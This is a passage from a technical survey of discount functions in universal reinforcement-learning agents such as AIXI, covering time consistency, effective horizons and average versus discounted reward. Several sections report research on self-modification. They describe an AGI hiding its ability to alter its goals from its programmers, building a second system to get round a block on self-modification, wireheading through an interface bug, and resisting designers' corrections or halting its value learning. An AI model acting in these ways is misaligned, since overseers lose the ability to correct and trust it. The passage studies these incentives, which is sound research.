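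Choices about money may not reveal whether an agent's discounting is time-consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate discounts money geometrically. At 1% a day, the agent on day 30 could choose the 110 dollars and immediately borrow 108.9 dollars against them, so it would have no reason to take the 100 dollars. Its spending plans could still be inconsistent. The argument also doesn't extend to reward, because an agent can't borrow against a future reward signal.

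### Agents that would not pay

Laibson (1997) credits Strotz with showing that people whose discount functions aren't exponential prefer to constrain their own future choices. This holds only if their discount weights shift over time and they foresee the shift. A naive agent doesn't foresee it, so it would give up nothing to constrain its future choices, however much its changes of plan harm it. AIXI with a sliding discount is naive in this sense.

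Some preference reversals also have causes that commitment wouldn't fix. *Myopia and Discounting* describes agents whose estimates of future rewards are noisier the more distant the rewards are. These agents combine each estimate with their prior expectation, so they behave as if they weighted future rewards by $1/(1+at)$. They reverse their preferences but don't want to commit themselves, because the reversals come from imperfect foresight rather than a lack of self-control.

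Even selves that foresee the conflict may be able to cooperate. Suppose the choice between 100 and 110 dollars returns every 40 days forever, and each self waits for the 110 if all earlier selves did and takes the 100 otherwise. With $\kappa=0.11$, a self that takes the 100 gains 0.90 but loses 1.45 in the next round alone, so it waits. This strategy is an equilibrium, and the agent doesn't need to precommit. With $\kappa=1$, the immediate gain is 45 and the loss in the next round is only 0.18. The self would have to count about $10^{78}$ later rounds for its losses to outweigh the gain.

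An agent could also choose one policy at the start and follow it without recalculating. It would then act just like the fixed-date successor. This is a sound design, but it isn't an option for an agent that recalculates at every step, as AIXI does by definition. Such an agent would first have to change how it makes decisions, which is itself a self-modification.

### Would an artificial agent rewrite itself?

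Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI could well have inconsistent preferences. They consider this almost certain if its objective emerges unpredictably from its code, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. That argument is weak, since every fixed-date discount is consistent, whatever its shape, and counting possible functions doesn't show which ones a development process would produce. Their other two routes are more plausible. An AGI might adopt human preferences, or its programmers might choose an inconsistent discount without realising the consequences.

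They give six reasons why such an AGI might still leave its objective alone, at least at first. For example, its creators may have blocked the change, or its objective may make self-modification unpleasant. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubts that either obstacle would stop a capable system for long. A system that dislikes changing its own code could, for instance, build a second system to run the modified computations.

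An AGI might also delay the change for strategic reasons. While its programmers still control it, it might want to hide from them that it can alter its goals. Or it might have more urgent things to do, because the universe is expanding and every nanosecond of delay puts some resources permanently out of reach.

An agent might also bind its later self by making that self less intelligent or less well informed. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor could make better decisions, so it might obey. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this approach is dangerous and fails if the earlier self can't foresee the situations that need instructions.

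Their last reason comes from relativity. The successor's weights depend on the time since the rewrite, but a copy that travels near the speed of light ages more slowly than the original. With $\kappa=1$ per year, an original that has aged 30 years discounts as if $\kappa$ were 1/31, and a copy that has aged only 10 years discounts as if it were 1/11. The two would disagree when they met again. A later self could even travel to change its own weights. This problem doesn't arise in the model of a universal agent, because the history determines the current step number.

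### Goal protection and its hidden assumption

Omohundro is better known for arguing that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change. A system with a new utility function would pursue different goals, which is usually bad by its present goals. He allows for three exceptions. A system may gain by changing its utility function if the function refers to its own stored form, if it takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or if adding a desire for retaliation and showing it to an opponent would act as a deterrent. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this last exception to later selves, which a time-inconsistent agent regards as, in some sense, other agents.

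If the discount weights restart at every step, an agent that leaves its formula alone will rank dated rewards differently tomorrow. It has to change the formula to protect its present ranking. Omohundro's reasoning therefore supports the change, and no exception is necessary.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the idea of goal protection into a theorem. In his model, a policy $\pi$ chooses both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will act next. Its value after a history $h$ with utility $u(h)$ is

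$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha') ,$$

where $v(\pi',ha')$ averages over the possible observations. The agent's policy $\pi^*$ always picks the pair with the highest value, and it replaces itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard proves that it never does so, provided that $\gamma$ is constant and the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then after some next observation, $\pi'$ would have a higher value than $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ chooses the best available pair at that point, so no policy can have a higher value.

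This last step requires today's agent and tomorrow's agent to measure value in the same way. Hibbard's general framework allows other discounts that depend on the delay, but for this proof he uses a constant $\gamma$ and concludes that the agent won't modify its utility function or its discount. The proof therefore assumes the time consistency that leaves the agent no reason to change its discount. It would also work for any weights attached to fixed dates, but not for hyperbolic weights that restart at each step. With those weights, an agent on day 0 strictly gains by switching to a policy that waits for the 110 dollars.

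### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which ways of calculating value lead an agent to protect its goals. Its agents can replace their policy or utility function at any step. A hedonistic agent judges future events by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges them by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if no modification could affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what the modified agent would do.

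One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because doing so gives it the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change or damage itself by accident. A realistic agent refuses because its successor would have no reason to win at chess.

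Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent switches to is as good as the original, judged by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. This improves on Hibbard's result, which depends on the rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Without that rule, his result shows only that some optimal policy involves no self-modification, which is true even for ignorant agents.

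All three results assume a constant $\gamma$. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent instead replans at every step, using hyperbolic weights that restart each time. These weights are raised to a power above 1 so that their sum is finite.

| Agent | Constant $\gamma$ | Weights that restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | sets its utility to 1 | sets its utility to 1 |
| Ignorant | is indifferent to modification | is indifferent to modification |
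| Realistic | makes only harmless changes | fixes its weights to dates |

The hedonistic result still holds because a utility of 1 at every step is the best outcome under any such weights. The ignorant agent, like a naive one, doesn't see that its later self will act differently. Only the guarantee for realistic agents fails. Its proof uses the value function of step 1 to evaluate every later choice, and a later self with restarted weights no longer maximises that value. An inconsistent discount therefore gives realistic agents, which understand self-modification best, a reason to use it.

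A time-consistent discount function removes one incentive to self-modify but leaves others. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the agent's utility function is designed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to stop the learning, because its later self would otherwise pursue different goals. If its designers make it take exploratory actions that lower its expected utility, it may modify itself to stop exploring. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also doesn't rule out the agent gaining control of the observations or rewards that its utility function takes as input.

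## Effective horizons, constant and growing

Any discount tied to fixed dates keeps an agent to its plans, so time consistency doesn't settle how far ahead the agent should look. Most of these discounts never drop to zero, so comparing them requires a softer notion of horizon. Hutter proposed one in 2006, the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

$$h_k=\min\{h\ge 0:\ \Gamma_{k+h}\le \tfrac12\,\Gamma_k\}.$$

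For example, suppose an agent at step $k$ earns 0.5 per step and has a single chance to take a training course that pays nothing for $n$ steps and then 1 at every later step. Declining has a normalised value of 0.5. Taking the course has a normalised value of $\Gamma_{k+n}/\Gamma_k$, the share of the remaining weight that falls after the course. The agent therefore enrols if the course is shorter than $h_k$ steps and otherwise has no reason to.

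The share of one half is only a convention. Aslanides uses the more general $\varepsilon$-effective horizon, the smallest $h$ with $\Gamma_{k+h}\le\varepsilon\,\Gamma_k$. For an agent that earns $\varepsilon$ per step, the course stops being worthwhile at this length. Because rewards never exceed 1, planning only as far as the $\varepsilon$-effective horizon changes the normalised value by at most $\varepsilon$. The agent in Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

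### The same horizon at every age

With geometric weights, $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k=\gamma^h$, which reaches one half at

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

For $\gamma=0.95$ this is 13.5, so the horizon is 14 steps, and for $\gamma=0.99$ it is 69. The age $k$ has cancelled out, so the horizon never changes. (The introduction to Hutter's 2006 paper gives it as $\ln(1/\gamma)$, which would be a twentieth of a step for $\gamma=0.95$. The table in the same paper has the right formula.)

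*Universal Intelligence* uses $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead, which is 20 steps for $\gamma=0.95$. This is a case of Hutter's quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, the time the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much of it as the present one. Rewards beyond either horizon still count, whereas a receding horizon cuts them off. With $\gamma=0.95$, 36% of the weight lies beyond the next 20 steps, and an agent that earns only 0.1 per step would take a course of up to 44 steps. Still, the weights fall quickly. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred.

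Choosing $\gamma$ therefore sets a time scale as arbitrary as a last step $m$, as Hutter objected. He had already written in 2000, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, that geometric discounting solves the mathematical problem of infinite sums but "is no real solution".

The training course illustrates his further objection that every bounded horizon is too short for some task. At an income of 0.5, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ turns down every course of 14 steps or more, even though each would permanently double its income. It does so at step 10 and still does so at step 10 million. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 only means that the agent turns down courses of 69 steps or more instead. The agent also cannot switch to a higher $\gamma$ as it gets older without becoming time-inconsistent.

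### Horizons that grow with age

Quadratic discounting avoids a constant horizon and stays consistent. Its weights are

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1},$$

so in the sum $\Gamma_k$ everything cancels except the first term, and $\Gamma_k=1/k$. Half of this is left at step $2k$, which makes the effective horizon exactly $k$. The agent looks as far ahead as it has already lived.

Such an agent resembles one with geometric discounting whose $\gamma$ keeps rising, except that its plans have accounted for the whole schedule of increases from the start.

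Power weights $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$ behave in much the same way. Replacing the sum by an integral gives $\Gamma_k\approx k^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$, which halves after about

$$h_k\approx\left(2^{1/(\beta-1)}-1\right)k$$

steps. The horizon is always a fixed multiple of the agent's age. The multiple is 1 for $\beta=2$, 3 for $\beta=1.5$ and 1,023 for $\beta=1.1$.

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the weights approach $1/k$, whose sum is infinite. The near-harmonic weights $1/(k\ln^2 k)$, starting from $k=2$, fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. For these weights, $\Gamma_k\approx1/\ln k$. Since $\ln k^2=2\ln k$, $\Gamma_k$ halves around step $k^2$, so the effective horizon is also about $k^2$. *Universal Intelligence* uses the name "near-harmonic" for $1/k^2$ instead.

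The following table gives half-weight horizons at three ages. It includes weights between geometric and power discounting, and the horizon for these intermediate weights grows with the square root of age.

| Discount | Weight of step $k$ | Horizon at age $k$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, $m=1{,}000$ | 1 up to step $m$ | half of what is left | 496 | 451 | 1 |
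| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | $0.95^k$ | constant | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | $0.99^k$ | constant | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$ | about $1.4\sqrt k$ | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, $\beta=1.5$ | $k^{-1.5}$ | about $3k$ | 29 | 299 | 2,999 |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $k^2$ | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 |

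A growing horizon partly answers the objection that some task always needs a longer one, because it helps with tasks that remain available until the agent is old enough. Suppose the agent can start a course of 100 steps at any time. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ never takes it. The quadratic agent plans from the start to enrol at step 241, and does so. However long the course, there is an age at which a quadratic agent will take it. But if the only chance to enrol comes at step 10, the quadratic agent refuses, because only an eleventh of its remaining weight falls after the course. The agent with $\gamma=0.99$ also refuses, but it would accept a 50-step course at step 10, whereas the quadratic agent would refuse that too.

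The half-weight horizon can also be misleading. Lamont and colleagues attribute their simulated agent's switch from small rewards to large ones, after about 100 steps, to its growing effective horizon. They used $\beta=1.01$, for which the multiple is $2^{100}-1$. Even at the first step, half of the weight lay roughly $10^{30}$ steps or more in the future, so by this measure the agent was not too short-sighted to pursue a reward six moves away. Yet at step 1 the same agent gives step 2 only about half the weight of the present step. An agent can have a long effective horizon and still discount steeply over the next few steps, because much of the weight can lie in a very long, thin tail.

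### The universal discount

In 2003, Hutter considered how long a horizon can get if the sum of rewards still has to be finite. His candidate gives step $k$ the weight

$$\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)},$$

where $K(k)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $k$, the length of its shortest program. The weights add up to at most 1, because the programming language lets no program be the beginning of another. For most $k$ they are no larger than $1/k$, and they never fall below a constant multiple of $1/(k\log^2 k)$, so on the whole they resemble near-harmonic weights.

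Hutter notes that the effective horizon of this discount grows faster than any computable function. A proof by contradiction shows that no computable function can bound it. Suppose a computable, increasing function $f$ did, so that at every step $k$ at least half of the remaining weight fell within the next $f(k)$ steps. Start at step 1, jump ahead by $f(1)$ steps, apply $f$ to the step reached, and jump again. After $n$ jumps, at most $2^{-n}$ of the original weight is left. But a program can compute the step reached from $n$ alone, and specifying $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so that step has weight at least some constant divided by $n^2$. For large $n$ this is far more than $2^{-n}$, which is a contradiction because the step's weight is part of the weight that is left.

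In the 2003 article, Hutter favours the universal discount over power discounting. He grants that a horizon proportional to age "might serve all needs" in practice, but is uncomfortable with limiting the horizon from the start. He argues that the universal discount can mimic every more short-sighted one. For any computable discount $\gamma_k$ with a finite sum, there is a constant $c$ such that $c\,\gamma_k$ never exceeds $2^{-K(k)}$. Users who want a less patient agent can therefore give rewards that shrink over time, keeping the reward at step $k$ below $c\,\gamma_k$ and so within the universal limit.

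This works if the rewards arrive already damped and the agent just adds them up. If the agent itself multiplies each reward by $2^{-K(k)}$, users would have to cancel that factor first, and no program can compute it. The universal discount also weights time steps oddly. A step such as $2^n$ has a very short description, so for large $n$ it gets on the order of $2^n$ times the weight of a typical step of about the same size. An agent with these weights would give up a huge number of ordinary rewards for one on a round-numbered step. Its choices would be consistent over time, but it is hard to see why anyone would want them.

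In a 2006 paper, Hutter advocated quadratic discounting because it neither needs nor introduces an artificial time scale, and because the agent becomes more farsighted in proportion to its age. Power discounts are also the boundary case in that paper's results on average reward. Those results assume weights that never rise over time, so they don't cover the universal discount. A year later, *Universal Intelligence* called quadratic discounting "more promising" than geometric discounting as a universal choice, but then used no discount.

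### When the clock starts

The weights of power discounting belong to dates, and dates need a starting point. Nothing in the theory says where to put it. A designer could just as well start the clock at $s+1$ instead of 1, with the weights

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{(k+s)(k+s+1)} .$$

The effective horizon is then $k+s$. Every choice of $s$ gives a time-consistent agent. The constant $s$ is itself a time scale, and it dominates the horizon until the agent is much older than $s$ steps. Choosing $s=0$ still sets a time scale, though less visibly, because it gives the first step half of the total weight.

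In the waiting example, where leaving at step $k$ yields a reward of $k/(k+1)$, when the agent leaves depends heavily on $s$. The quadratic agent leaves at the first step $k$ for which $2k^2+3k\ge s$.

| Clock at the first step | Leaves at step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 101 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 1,001 | 22 | 0.957 |

With a new clock, this supposedly farsighted agent does as badly as a greedy one. A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.9$ does better, earning 0.75. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help, because with any power weights $k^{-\beta}$ and a new clock, the discounted value of leaving is highest at step 1.

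Resetting an agent's clock to 1 can make it abandon a plan partway through. Suppose the quadratic agent that enrolled in the 100-step course at step 241 is restarted after 50 steps of training. The restart lowers the normalised value of finishing the course from $291/341\approx0.85$ to $1/51\approx0.02$, so the agent drops out and goes back to earning 0.5. If the course lets it resume where it left off, it will return 120 steps later. Restarting the clock at every step would produce a sliding discount that isn't geometric and is therefore time-inconsistent.

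In Hutter's model the step number is the length of the history, so a clock can go back to 1 only if the agent also loses everything it has observed. A short horizon may then be reasonable, because an agent with little experience has little basis for long plans. Hutter describes power discounting as limiting the agent's farsightedness to a multiple of its history. But engineers can give a copy all of the original's knowledge and a new clock, and the copy's short horizon then lacks that justification. If the original is at step 1,000 and both are offered the 100-step course, the original values it at 0.91 and accepts, while the copy values it at 0.01 and declines. If the copy inherits the clock as well, they agree.

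Power discounting has the advantage that an agent's horizon in seconds, at a given age, does not depend on the length of its steps. Suppose a designer shortens an agent's steps from one second to a tenth of a second. The horizon of a geometric agent with $\gamma=0.95$ then falls from 14 seconds to 1.4, unless the designer raises $\gamma$ to 0.9949. A quadratic agent that has run for 1,000 seconds has a horizon of 1,000 seconds in either case, because with the shorter steps it has taken ten times as many steps and looks ten times as many steps ahead. With near-harmonic weights, the shorter steps increase the horizon after 1,000 seconds from about 12 days to about 116 days.

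The advantage holds only if the step length stays the same. If the steps become ten times shorter after 1,000 seconds, the quadratic agent's horizon drops to 100 seconds unless the designer resets the counter from 1,000 to 10,000. A geometric agent needs a correction to $\gamma$ too, but restarts and copies don't affect its patience, because its relative weights depend only on the delay. Among consistent discounts, only geometric ones have weights like this. A designer who wants a consistent agent that discounts must therefore choose either a time scale or a starting date.

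### The comparison with human planning

Hutter supports a horizon proportional to age with an observation about people, made in 2000 and repeated in 2003 and 2006. He writes that a person aged $k$ years usually doesn't plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years. This comparison has the merit of holding in any unit of time. But Hutter offers it as an impression, without data, and it sets only an upper limit, so people's horizons could satisfy it without growing in proportion to their age.

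Lattimore and Hutter make a weaker claim, that children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults also think about retirement. This is consistent with some growth in the horizon, but it doesn't establish a rate of growth or show that the discount weights change. Adults know more than children about what the next twenty years may bring and have more control over it, so they could plan further ahead with the same discount.

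People's plans depend on both their discount weights and their expectations, and Hutter's observation is not enough to separate the two. At 80, a quadratic discounter has half of its remaining weight after the age of 160, and few 80-year-olds plan that far ahead. This is weaker evidence against proportional growth than it seems, because an agent with quadratic weights would also make mostly short plans at 80 if its beliefs about its environment included a realistic risk of dying.

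Short delays are a better test, since the risk of dying hardly matters over a few weeks. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks, but prefer the 50 dollars if both payments are three years further away. A quadratic discounter aged 30, counting in days, discounts the later payment by only 0.4%, to about 49.80 dollars. It would take the 20 dollars only during the first five weeks of its life. At 30 it is therefore more patient over a few weeks than these people are, even if its horizon over a lifetime resembles theirs.

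## Long-run average reward and discounted value

Users can judge a long-running agent by its average reward so far, while the agent acts on the discounted value of its future rewards. Whether the two values converge depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. In 2006 Hutter worked out the relationship for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, from any environment.

After $m$ steps the average is

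$$U_m=\frac{r_1+\dots+r_m}{m},$$

and its limit as $m$ grows, if there is one, is the long-run average $U$. As before, $V_k$ is the normalised discounted value at step $k$. Its limit as $k$ grows, if there is one, is the limiting discounted value $V$. The average covers the agent's whole life from step 1, whereas $V$ covers only what lies ahead of an ever older agent. Hutter assumes that the weights $\gamma_t$ are positive, have a finite sum and never rise over time.

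### Runs of reward

Suppose the rewards alternate between 1 and 0. Their long-run average is 1/2. With normalized geometric weights, the discounted value is $1/(1+\gamma)$ before each 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ before each 0. For $\gamma=0.9$ it alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever, so the limiting value $V$ doesn't exist.

Longer runs make the contrast greater. Each sequence in the table alternates runs of ones and zeros, starting with ones. A single number is a limit, and a range gives the extremes between which the average or value oscillates in the long run.

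| Rewards | Average | Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1/2 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second row, a run of 51 ones starts at step 1,276. From then on, the average reward stays between about 0.49 and 0.51. The geometric agent's horizon is much shorter than the run, so its value is above 0.99 when the run starts and below 0.01 when the zeros begin. The quadratic agent's horizon equals its age, and the run has about 4% of the remaining weight. The agent's value therefore averages over many runs and also stays between about 0.49 and 0.51.

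In the third row, each run is about as long as all the steps before it, so it moves the average substantially. A run that starts at step $k$ ends at step $2k-1$ and has half of the quadratic agent's remaining weight. The quadratic value is therefore $1/2+1/8+1/32+\dots=2/3$ at the start of a run of ones and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros. With near-harmonic weights, the horizon grows faster than the runs. The run that starts at step 1,024 gets about 9% of the remaining weight, later runs get less, and the value converges to 1/2 even though the average does not converge.

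### Hutter's three results

Hutter uses the quasi-horizon from the previous section, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, to measure how the horizon grows. The important quantity is its ratio to the agent's age $k$, $\Gamma_k/(k\gamma_k)$. This ratio tends to 0 for geometric weights, to 1 for quadratic weights, and to $1/(\beta-1)$ for power weights with exponent $\beta$. For near-harmonic weights it grows without limit, roughly like $\ln k$.

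He proved the following:

- If $U$ exists and the quasi-horizon grows at least linearly, so that $k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ stays bounded, then $V$ exists and equals $U$.
- If $V$ exists and the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly, so that $\Gamma_k/(k\gamma_k)$ stays bounded, then $U$ exists and equals $V$.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the quasi-horizon grows.

Power weights, including quadratic ones, meet both growth conditions. With them, either both limits exist or neither does.

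The proof of the first result cuts the weights into horizontal layers. Because the weights never rise, one can stack them up from flat layers, where the layer that ends at step $j$ has height $\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1}$. Within a layer, all rewards from step $k$ to step $j$ count equally. Their sum is the total up to step $j$ minus the total before step $k$, which gives

$$V_k=\frac1{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}(\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1})\,\bigl[\,jU_j-(k-1)U_{k-1}\bigr].$$

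Suppose that from step $k-1$ on, every average lies within $\varepsilon$ of $U$. Then $V_k$ differs from $U$ by at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2(k-1)\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\right)\varepsilon .$$

For quadratic weights, the bracket is always below 3, so the value settles when the average does. For geometric weights with $\gamma=0.9$, the bracket is 201 at step 1,001 and keeps growing, so an average that has settled to within 0.01 by then gives no useful bound on the value.

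The second proof reverses the construction and builds an average out of discounted values. Take the rewards from step $k$ to step $m$. Their average is a weighted sum of $V_k,\dots,V_m$, minus a correction for the rewards after step $m$, which those values also count. The correction is $c\,V_{m+1}$ with

$$c=\frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{(m-k+1)\,\gamma_m}.$$

If all these values lie within $\varepsilon$ of $V$, the average lies within $(1+2c)\varepsilon$ of $V$. When $k$ is near $m/2$, $c$ is at most about twice the ratio of quasi-horizon to age. The growth condition keeps this ratio bounded, so the average over the second half of any long history approaches $V$. The same argument applies to the first half, which is a shorter history, and repeating it covers all but a negligible part of the whole.

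For geometric weights, this second result has a much simpler proof. The step-by-step formula for the value gives

$$r_k=\frac{V_k-\gamma V_{k+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Under geometric discounting, $V_k$ converges only if the rewards converge to the same limit, in which case their average does too.

The proof of the third result builds on the first two. If the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly, the second result applies. Otherwise the quasi-horizon exceeds the agent's age at infinitely many steps. At those steps the bracket in the first proof is below 3, so the values there approach $U$. Since $V$ exists by assumption, it must equal $U$. This argument also covers discounts whose horizons alternate between growing faster and slower than linearly, to which neither of the first two results applies.

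### Why the conditions can't be weaker

Hutter shows that for every monotone discount that violates one of the growth conditions, the corresponding result fails for some reward sequence. If the horizon is too short, the sequence has rare runs of ones that are long compared with the horizon but short compared with the agent's age. For $\gamma=0.9$, suppose a run of seven ones starts at each of steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, with zeros everywhere else. The average reward tends to 0, but each run has 52% of the remaining discount weight when it begins, so the value rises above one half at the start of every run.

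If the horizon grows too fast, a run of equal rewards can be long compared with the agent's age but short compared with the horizon. Suppose runs of reward 1 start at steps 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each start the square of the previous one, with reward 0 between runs. Each run lasts until the agent's age has doubled. The average reward reaches at least 1/2 at the end of every run and falls almost to 0 before the next. With near-harmonic weights, the run from step 65,536 carries about 6% of the remaining weight, and each later run carries about half the share of the previous one. The value therefore tends to 0 while the average keeps oscillating.

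The weights must also never rise. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount gives no weight to the steps that pay 1, the value is always 0 and the average is 1/2. Small, smooth increases can cause the same trouble. With the weights $[2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2k})]/k^2$ and runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the peaks of the cosine fall on the runs of zeros. The value then settles at about 0.34 instead of 1/2. (Hutter gives $1/2-1/\pi$, about 0.18, which is correct if the 2 in front of the cosine is a 1.)

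### Letting γ approach 1

Hutter's $V$ keeps the discount fixed while the agent's age increases. One can instead keep the agent at step 1 and let $\gamma$ approach 1. For alternating rewards, the value $1/(1+\gamma)$ is then 0.526 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5025 at $\gamma=0.99$, and it tends to the average of 1/2. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) explains that a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood implies that, for bounded rewards, this limit exists exactly when the long-run average does, and that the two are equal.

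The result depends on the order of the two limits. If $\gamma$ is fixed, the agent's age eventually exceeds its horizon by any factor, and the value reflects only the current run. If the agent stays at step 1 while $\gamma \to 1$, the horizon grows and the value covers more and more of the sequence.

If there is no long-run average, the value also keeps swinging as $\gamma$ approaches 1, though never beyond the range of the average. For runs of doubling length, the average moves between 1/3 and 2/3, but the value moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503. Bishop and colleagues construct runs whose lengths grow like the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, for which both the average and the value swing all the way between 0 and 1.

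### From reward sequences to policies

All these results concern a single sequence of rewards, so they don't imply that the policy with the best discounted value also has the best average. Suppose an agent chooses once, at step 1, between a reward of 0.3 at every step and a reward of 1 for five steps followed by zeros forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second option is worth $1-0.9^5\approx0.41$, so the agent takes it. Along the chosen path, $U$ and $V$ agree because both are 0, but the other option would have given an average of 0.3.

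A growing horizon helps only if the choice comes late enough. At step 1, the quadratic agent also takes the five rewards of 1, because they carry 5/6 of its discount weight. At step 100 they carry less than 5%, so the agent refuses them.

The damage is permanent because the agent can't go back. Leike proves that if the environment is recoverable and the discount meets certain conditions, a discount-optimal policy falls behind the best total reward by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) defines a recoverable environment as one in which an agent that has followed even the worst policy can switch to the best one and still obtain most of the value. A growing horizon makes recoverability easier to satisfy because the agent has more time to recover. With geometric discounting, the environment would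 have to allow ever faster recovery.

In finite environments, a high enough $\gamma$ removes the conflict. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reviews the theory for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In any such process, some policy is optimal for every $\gamma$ above a certain threshold. This policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it has the highest long-run average reward. It can also be better than other policies with the same average. In one of the paper's examples, two policies each earn a total of 2 before reaching a state that gives no further reward. Both average 0, but discounting favours the one that earns its reward sooner.

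A universal agent can't use this result to choose $\gamma$, because the threshold depends on the environment. Taking the training course from the previous section always gives the higher average reward, but for every $\gamma$ below 1, a geometric agent will decline the course if it is long enough.

The threshold can be extreme even in fairly small environments. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study two-player games with finitely many states, which include one-agent problems as a special case. They cite examples with $n$ states and chance events in which Blackwell optimality requires $1/(1-\gamma)$ to be on the order of $2^{n/3}$, which is about a billion for 90 states. Guaranteeing only the best average can require a much smaller value. In games without chance whose rewards are whole numbers between $-W$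 and $W$, it is enough for $1/(1-\gamma)$ to exceed $8Wn^3$. Raising $\gamma$ far above the threshold slows standard methods, because their running time grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dewanto and Gallagher add that rounding errors can then hide the small differences that separate a Blackwell-optimal policy from others with the same average.

With infinitely many states, a policy that is optimal for all $\gamma$ near 1 may not be optimal for the average, as Flynn (1974) showed by a counterexample in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*. A sequence from Bishop and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its rewards are 0 from step $k!$ up to just before step $2k!$, for every $k$, and 1 otherwise. Its average repeatedly drops to about 1/2, but its discounted value stays above or close to 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent with $\gamma$ close enough to 1 therefore prefers this sequence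 to a constant reward of 0.7, while someone who judges by the lowest level to which the average keeps returning prefers the constant.

The best achievable values can disagree too, even when the limits agree for every policy. In the version of the waiting example where leaving at step $k$ gives a reward of 1 at each of the next $k$ steps, an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps does best by leaving halfway, for an average of 1/2. A geometric agent at step 1 gets $\gamma^k-\gamma^{2k}$ from leaving at step $k$, which is never more than 1/4. For $\gamma=0.99$ it leaves at step 69. As $m$ grows or $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best values stay at 1/2 and 1/4, but the best step at which to leave grows without bound. Every fixed policy has a long-run average of 0, and the limiting policy never leaves.

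Khlopin (2016), in *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, gives a condition that rules out such disagreement. If the best average over $m$ steps converges uniformly, meaning at a common rate from all starting situations, then the best discounted value converges to the same limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the reverse also holds. The waiting example does not meet this condition, because an agent that left very late still has a long run of ones ahead. For every $m$, some situations therefore have a best average of 1, even though the rewards eventually run out in each of them.

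*General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) notes that even when the best values converge uniformly, there may be no single policy that does well over all long horizons. Where such a policy does exist, the choice between average and discounted reward matters less. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (Khlopin, 2018) proves that if the best values converge uniformly and one policy is uniformly optimal for long-run averages, the same policy is uniformly optimal for discounted values with $\gamma$ near 1, and vice versa.

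## Horizon length, exploration and learning

An agent that explores gives up reward now for knowledge that may bring more reward later. Under its discount function, exploring is worthwhile only if enough weight falls on the time steps when the agent can use that knowledge. The horizon therefore determines how much the agent explores, and so whether it ever learns to act well.

### Settling for the worse arm

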